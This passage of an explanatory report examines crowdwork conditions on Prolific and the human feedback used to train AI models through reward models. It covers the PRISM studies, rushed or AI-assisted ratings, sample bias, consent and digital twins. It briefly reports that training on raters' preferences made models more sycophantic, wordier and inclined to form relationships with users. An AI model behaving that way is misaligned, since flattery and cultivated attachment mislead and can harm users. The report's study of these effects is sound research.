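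In 2025, for example, 40% of respondents across all platforms didn't know about appeal processes, 31% had experienced non-payment and 38% had experienced late payment. Fairwork surveyed up to 70 people on each global platform, so Prolific participants probably made up no more than about 9% of the total. If all 70 knew about appeal processes, 44% of respondents on the other platforms would be unaware of them, compared with 34% if none of the 70 knew. Both cases are consistent with the overall figure of 40%, so readers can learn almost nothing about Prolific from it.

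The figures on unpaid time have the same limitation. In 2022 Fairwork found that respondents spent an average of more than 8.5 hours a week on unpaid tasks such as looking for work, and that 186 of 613 had completed a task without being paid for it. Many respondents were freelancers who had to write proposals or compete for clients, which Prolific participants don't do. In 2023 Fairwork reported separately on 250 people doing small online tasks, who worked 23.5 hours a week, including 6 hours 18 minutes unpaid, and earned about $2.15 an hour. Their work is closer to that of Prolific participants, but they came from five other platforms.

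Fairwork's way of finding respondents may also hide some problems. In 2025, it recruited them through the platform itself for 11 of the 16 platforms. This is a sensible way to reach people who really work there, but it misses anyone whose account the platform has closed. If Prolific was one of the 11, the survey left out the people best placed to say whether Prolific's appeals work.

### Is the scoring too subjective?

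Scale, the American company that owns Remotasks, called the evaluation "overly subjective in key areas" in a comment printed in the 2025 report. Remotasks had made 11 changes, including new guidance on appealing against deactivation and a base payment for time spent loading and reviewing tasks, but its score rose only from 1 to 2.

Scale has an obvious interest in a higher score, and a platform that started with very bad terms could make 11 improvements and still have bad terms. But several criteria depend on judgement, such as whether an appeal is "non-arduous" or a notice period "reasonable". The complete turnover in the due-process point between 2022 and 2023 suggests that Fairwork hasn't always applied these criteria consistently.

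Fairwork says it cross-checks what platforms tell it against documents and worker surveys, and has other researchers review the scores. This should catch a policy that workers contradict, but it is less useful when a platform provides little evidence. Seven platforms, including Prolific, belong to a working group that Fairwork set up for managers in 2024. They averaged 6.6 points in 2025, while the other nine averaged 1.2. Fairer platforms may be more willing to join, and Fairwork's advice may have improved them, but managers who cooperate can also supply documents that outsiders would not find.

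The scores would be much easier to check if Fairwork published its reasons for withholding points. Participants could see whether Prolific is missing the due-process point because it doesn't explain account holds, because its appeals take too long, or because of something it could fix by adding a paragraph to its terms.

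## What this means for human feedback used in AI alignment

AI developers use people's judgements to steer models towards the answers people want. Typically, a model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the best or scores each one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer, and train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. People also evaluate finished models and do red-teaming, which means trying to provoke harmful or mistaken answers.

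Reward models commonly turn the gap between two scores into a probability:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Developers adjust the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made, so anything that distorts those choices also distorts what the model learns. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the choices directly, but they have the same weakness.

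### Alignment studies that recruited on Prolific

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a large public dataset of this kind, collected through Prolific. It had 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries and recruited in late 2023. They described themselves and how they thought AI should behave, then held up to six conversations with a selection of 21 models. They wrote their own opening prompts, rated up to four answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued with the model they rated highest. The pay was £9 an hour, Prolific's recommended rate, and the work took 70 minutes on average.

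Two years later, 530 of them returned for a follow-up that paid £12 an hour and took 52 minutes on average. For this study, *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had trained versions of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the 2023 ratings. In blind comparisons, participants preferred these versions to both the original model and one given a description of the participant in its prompt. Tailoring a model to each person brought little improvement over training it on everyone's ratings together.

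Training on the ratings also made the models more sycophantic, wordier and more likely to try to form a relationship with the user. People reward these traits in a short test, but Kirk and colleagues warn that they may do harm in the long run. The raters came from one of the better-scoring platforms and were paid one and a half times its minimum, so decent conditions don't by themselves make feedback safe to train on.

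Other AI studies use Prolific for testing rather than training, and their pay varies. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), on AI agents that represent a person's preferences, offered £12 an hour, which is at the generous end. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) compared models with participants paid $2 per 15 minutes, or $8 an hour, to judge the accuracy of political headlines. The paper says this rate meets or exceeds Prolific's recommended minimum, but it meets only the compulsory minimum.

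Much feedback work goes through other companies, so Prolific's record can't represent all of it. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023) examined 271 papers that collected data from crowdworkers, all from two leading AI conferences. Four named Prolific, while more than half named Amazon Mechanical Turk. Many didn't name a platform, and the papers date from 2018 to 2022, so Prolific's share may be larger now.

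### Pay per task and careless ratings

A fixed reward gives raters a reason to hurry. Someone paid £3 for 20 comparisons earns £9 an hour by spending a minute on each, and £18 an hour by spending half a minute. Prolific's pay rule doesn't discourage this, because if most participants rush, the median time falls and the study appears to pay better.

The effect on a reward model depends on what people do when they hurry. Suppose careful raters choose answer A over answer B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a one-point gap in reward. If a fifth of all judgements are instead made at random, A's share falls to 68% and the gap shrinks to about 0.78. The reward model still ranks A first, and more data can make up for much of the noise.

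A shortcut that many raters share does more damage. If a quarter of raters pick the longer answer regardless of quality, and 60% of the rest prefer a short, accurate one, the short answer gets only 45% of the votes. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would reinforce the wrong ranking in the reward model.

Participants in PRISM gave longer answers higher scores, even though the researchers had told the models to stay under 50 words. But the extra length may have made those answers more useful, so the higher scores don't show that participants were rushing.

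Evidence that higher pay would produce more careful ratings is also thin. *A Simple Formula for Predicting the Time to Complete a Study*, an analysis of Mechanical Turk surveys by CloudResearch, a company that sells recruitment services, reports that respondents spent less time per question in long surveys whatever the pay rate. The company allows that higher rates than those it reviewed might make a difference. Time per question is only a rough guide to care, and answering surveys differs from comparing model answers. Still, the result suggests that shortening a task may improve ratings more than raising its hourly rate. People deserve fair pay whether or not it improves the data.

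### Rejection and the expected answer

Raters who fear rejection may choose the answer they think the researcher wants. Suppose a participant is about to earn £3 and believes that an honest but unusual answer raises the risk of rejection by two percentage points. Giving that answer would cost them 6p on average and put their account at some risk, and they wouldn't be paid more for being honest. Raters are most tempted to do this when researchers check ratings against a "correct" answer or the majority view.

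This is a plausible inference, but none of the alignment studies described here varied the threat of rejection to see whether ratings changed. Prolific's rules limit the danger because they don't let researchers reject someone for holding an unpopular opinion. PRISM went further by giving participants no definition of a good answer, which left them little to guess at.

Some participants may instead pass the task to a chatbot. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), an experiment with 250 respondents on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, cites earlier estimates and anecdotal evidence that put AI use between 5% and 35%. The researchers paid everyone the equivalent of $15 an hour, including those they suspected of using AI. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), a German survey of 1,201 people, only 6% admitted using AI to write or choose answers.

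*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) provides more direct evidence by matching participants' ChatGPT histories to their Prolific records. AI-assisted submissions were rare, but researchers routinely approved them. Of 767 regular ChatGPT users who had already donated their histories, 408 supplied usable records for the main analysis. People who had submitted AI-assisted work had good reason to drop out, so the true rate could be higher.

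Prolific's own research also found little sign of chatbots in survey data. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't given outside researchers its authenticity checker. Prolific's study also used participants with high approval ratings, which are weak evidence that someone doesn't use AI if researchers routinely approve AI-assisted work.

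PRISM-X shows what alignment data would lose if chatbots replaced human raters. In the study, GPT-4o played each of the 530 participants and repeated the experiment. It ranked the models in roughly the same order overall, but it predicted individual judgements poorly, raised different topics and varied far less than the real people. It was also more easily swayed by an answer's position on the screen. A developer who looked only at the overall ranking might not notice that a chatbot had done the rating.

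### Whose preferences count

PRISM provides direct evidence that the choice of raters affects which model wins. One model dropped seven places in the ranking when Kirk and colleagues counted only participants in Asia, and another gained seven when they counted only those in Africa. Random samples of 100 people also produced noisy rankings, so some of these movements may be due to chance.

In simulations, different groups each chose one model for everybody. When only American men chose, Americans as a whole tended to get a model they liked less. When 100 white Americans chose, the average result for the whole population was better than when a representative sample of 100 people chose, but non-white participants were worse off. The most popular model was the first choice of only 45% of Americans who saw it beside three others.

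Prolific's participant pool limits who can take part in such a study. Outside Britain and the US, its participants came mostly from Europe and North America, so the researchers ran 33 country studies to spread recruitment more evenly. The final sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English. The problem also affects opinion research on AI. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares Prolific samples with nationally representative ones from Ipsos and other panels.

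Pay can also change who is in the sample. *Unlocking Insights into Prolific* describes an experiment on how pay and study length affect who takes part, using each person's reservation wage, the lowest hourly rate they would accept. A study that pays $8 an hour excludes everyone who won't work for less than $10, so the feedback doesn't include their views.

Bans and approval filters probably have a similar effect, though nobody has measured it in alignment data. *A Penny for Your Prompts* accepted only people with approval rates above 98%, which excludes someone with 40 approved submissions and one rejection. Random rejections and bans would shrink the pool without biasing it, but Prolific's triggers for bans include VPNs and shared payment accounts, which may be more common among people who travel, live in shared households or want more privacy. Those people might have different views on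 how an AI system should handle personal information.

### Consent and disturbing material

Some data work exposes people to violent or sexual material so that a model can learn to recognise it. Hawkins and Mittelstadt cite research linking such work to severe psychological harm. They also cite criticism that unclear instructions leave crowdworkers unable to give meaningful consent. These sources cover crowdwork and content moderation generally, so they don't show how often Prolific participants face either problem.

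Participants can consent more easily to one task than to everything that may follow from it. PRISM had ethics approval and informed consent, and it steered participants towards personal values and controversial subjects such as abortion. The researchers published the conversations without removing offensive content, so that others could study safety. They replaced names with coded identifiers but acknowledged that privacy risks remained. For the follow-up, they asked participants for permission to link their new data to the old.

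A consent form may have to cover a lot. In the study of preference agents, participants read sixteen statements, on matters including recording, withdrawal within a month and reuse of their data, before giving a single yes or no. Such a form protects people who read it closely, but it gives less protection to someone who wants the £12 an hour and objects to only one statement, because they have to accept all sixteen to take part.

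### Research ethics in AI papers

Hawkins and Mittelstadt checked whether AI researchers report the safeguards that other fields expect. They searched papers accepted at the NeurIPS (2018–2021) and ICLR (2018–2022) conferences for terms such as "annotator", then read the matches to find those that had collected new data from crowdworkers. They compared these with papers that used Mechanical Turk, taken from Springer's AI and psychology journals and from CHI, a conference on how people use computers.

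| Papers | Number | Ethics review | Pay | Consent | Demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 128 | 5% | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| NeurIPS | 143 | 10% | 24% | 8% | 9% |
| Springer AI journals | 275 | 11% | 22% | 11% | 25% |
| CHI | 66 | 42% | 74% | 41% | 62% |
| Springer psychology journals | 268 | 72% | 65% | 72% | 90% |

The percentages in the table show how many papers mentioned each item. Researchers may have obtained consent or ethics approval without reporting it, so some of the 95% of ICLR papers that don't mention a review may have had one. But readers can't check pay or consent that a paper leaves out, and without demographics, they can't tell whose preferences went into the data.

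Differences in the type of study explain at most part of the gap in how often papers mention ethics review. Nearly all the psychology papers studied people's behaviour, while 70% of the conference papers asked people to evaluate something. But among behavioural studies alone, 73% of psychology papers mentioned ethics review, compared with 45% of NeurIPS papers and none of the nine ICLR papers.

Publishing rules can help when they are specific. In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist that asked authors about workers' hourly wage and ethics review. The share of crowdsourcing papers disclosing pay rose from 12% to 54%, but the share mentioning ethics review rose only from 18% to 19%. Authors can always report a wage, but they may think ethics review doesn't apply to their study.

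### Participants, contractors or employees

That uncertainty comes from a dispute over whether raters are research subjects or workers. US ethics boards oversee research on "human subjects", broadly living people about whom a researcher gathers information. A participant in a psychology experiment is clearly the subject, but someone who marks one chatbot answer as better than another can look more like a worker, with the model as the subject. Hawkins and Mittelstadt distinguish data enrichment from behavioural research in this way.

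PRISM shows why it is hard to separate data work from research on human subjects. Its participants supplied training data, but they also disclosed their religion, values and political concerns. If a company collected the same ratings without planning to publish research, its raters would have a weaker claim to an ethics review, even though they did the same task.

Being a research participant doesn't settle a person's employment status, because the two statuses carry different protections. Research ethics gives participants a review of the risks, informed consent and the right to withdraw, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum wage. An ethics board approved the headline study that paid $8 an hour, for example. Contractors can turn down work and enforce their contracts, but unlike employees, they aren't guaranteed a minimum wage either.

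The case for treating someone as an employee is strongest when a company sets their hours and supervises them closely, and weakest when they only do an occasional 20-minute study. Ethics review seems worth having in both cases, since being an employee doesn't make a disturbing task less disturbing. A sensible arrangement would give people both employment protections and ethics review where they qualify.

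### Other vendors and the end of Mechanical Turk

Conditions on other platforms are often worse than on Prolific. Fairwork found in 2023 that people doing small online tasks earned $2.15 an hour, roughly a quarter of Prolific's $8 minimum. The Fairwork figure includes unpaid time and Prolific's minimum doesn't, so the real gap is probably smaller. Hawkins and Mittelstadt cite an estimate of about $3 an hour for Mechanical Turk, where clients could offer as little as one cent per task.

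For skilled work, developers want people who can explain why an answer is good. Prolific has recruited more than 1,500 participants to compare and explain model outputs, as well as smaller groups of finance specialists and others. Their experience may differ greatly from that of people who answer general surveys, so pay and complaints in one group are a poor guide to those in the other.

Mechanical Turk stopped taking new customers on 30 July 2026 and closed on 30 September, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Clients had until 30 October to approve or reject finished work, after which Amazon approved the rest automatically. Amazon's data-labelling service, SageMaker Ground Truth, also lost access to Turk workers.

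Workers had about a month's notice that Mechanical Turk was closing. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, writes that most of those she met heard the news from one another. Kauffman, who relied on the site as a full-time job while ill and later became an organiser, describes mass rejections, suspensions by faulty algorithms and bans on people who shared an internet address with family. Amazon and its supporters had argued that Turk was never meant to be a full-time job, much as Prolific argues about itself. Kauffman replies that she had no meaningful choice, and workers can depend on a platform for their living whether or not it was meant for that.

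It is unclear whether the closure has affected Prolific's pool. Osbourne later reported that more than 350,000 people had been active in the previous 90 days, up 20% since the start of May. But the pool was already growing quickly months before Amazon announced the closure, and newcomers have to get past a waitlist that Sacra, an investment research firm, puts at 2 million people.

Prolific wanted Turk's clients. In June Osbourne suggested that readers tell colleagues still using Turk about Prolific, and offered first-time researchers a £50 coupon. Existing participants would have more studies to share if clients moved to Prolific faster than workers did, but studies would fill up sooner if workers moved faster.

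### Digital twins

Some researchers hope to replace repeated surveys with "digital twins", AI models that use a person's past answers to predict what they would say next. In research Prolific announced in November 2026, participants were mostly sceptical of the idea and wanted ownership, control and a share of the earnings from twins built with their data (Prolific, *Majority of Survey Participants View AI Replacements with Skepticism*, 2026).

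Prolific has a commercial interest in this finding, because convincing twins would reduce demand for the people it supplies. It also earns money from the development of twins, and provided participants for a public dataset of more than 180,000 responses that researchers built to test twins against real people. The participants have an interest too, since a twin could take their paid work.

Independent work gives some support to the scepticism. In the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) found that twins estimated public opinion poorly, with particularly large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. But people don't object to every use of AI in surveys. In the German study, 43% said they were somewhat likely, and 26% very likely, to join a panel in which AI supplied some of the answers, which would leave them fewer questions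 to answer without replacing them.

The demand for a share of earnings is easy to understand. Suppose someone receives £10 for the answers used to build a twin, and the twin then completes 50 surveys that would have paid them £1 each. They have lost £40 overall. A 20% share of the £50 would double their payment to £20, which is still £30 less than they would have earned by doing the surveys themselves.

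It may be easier to give crowdworkers control than income. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), workers trained a digital twin, tested it and gave feedback before the researcher could see the final results.

Kirk and colleagues note that the people whose feedback makes AI models work don't usually share in the profits. One person's contribution to a model trained on pooled ratings is hard to trace, but the personalised model in PRISM-X stored a separate set of learned numbers for each participant. Researchers could in principle let participants inspect or delete their own set, although what the model had learned from their ratings would remain in its shared weights.
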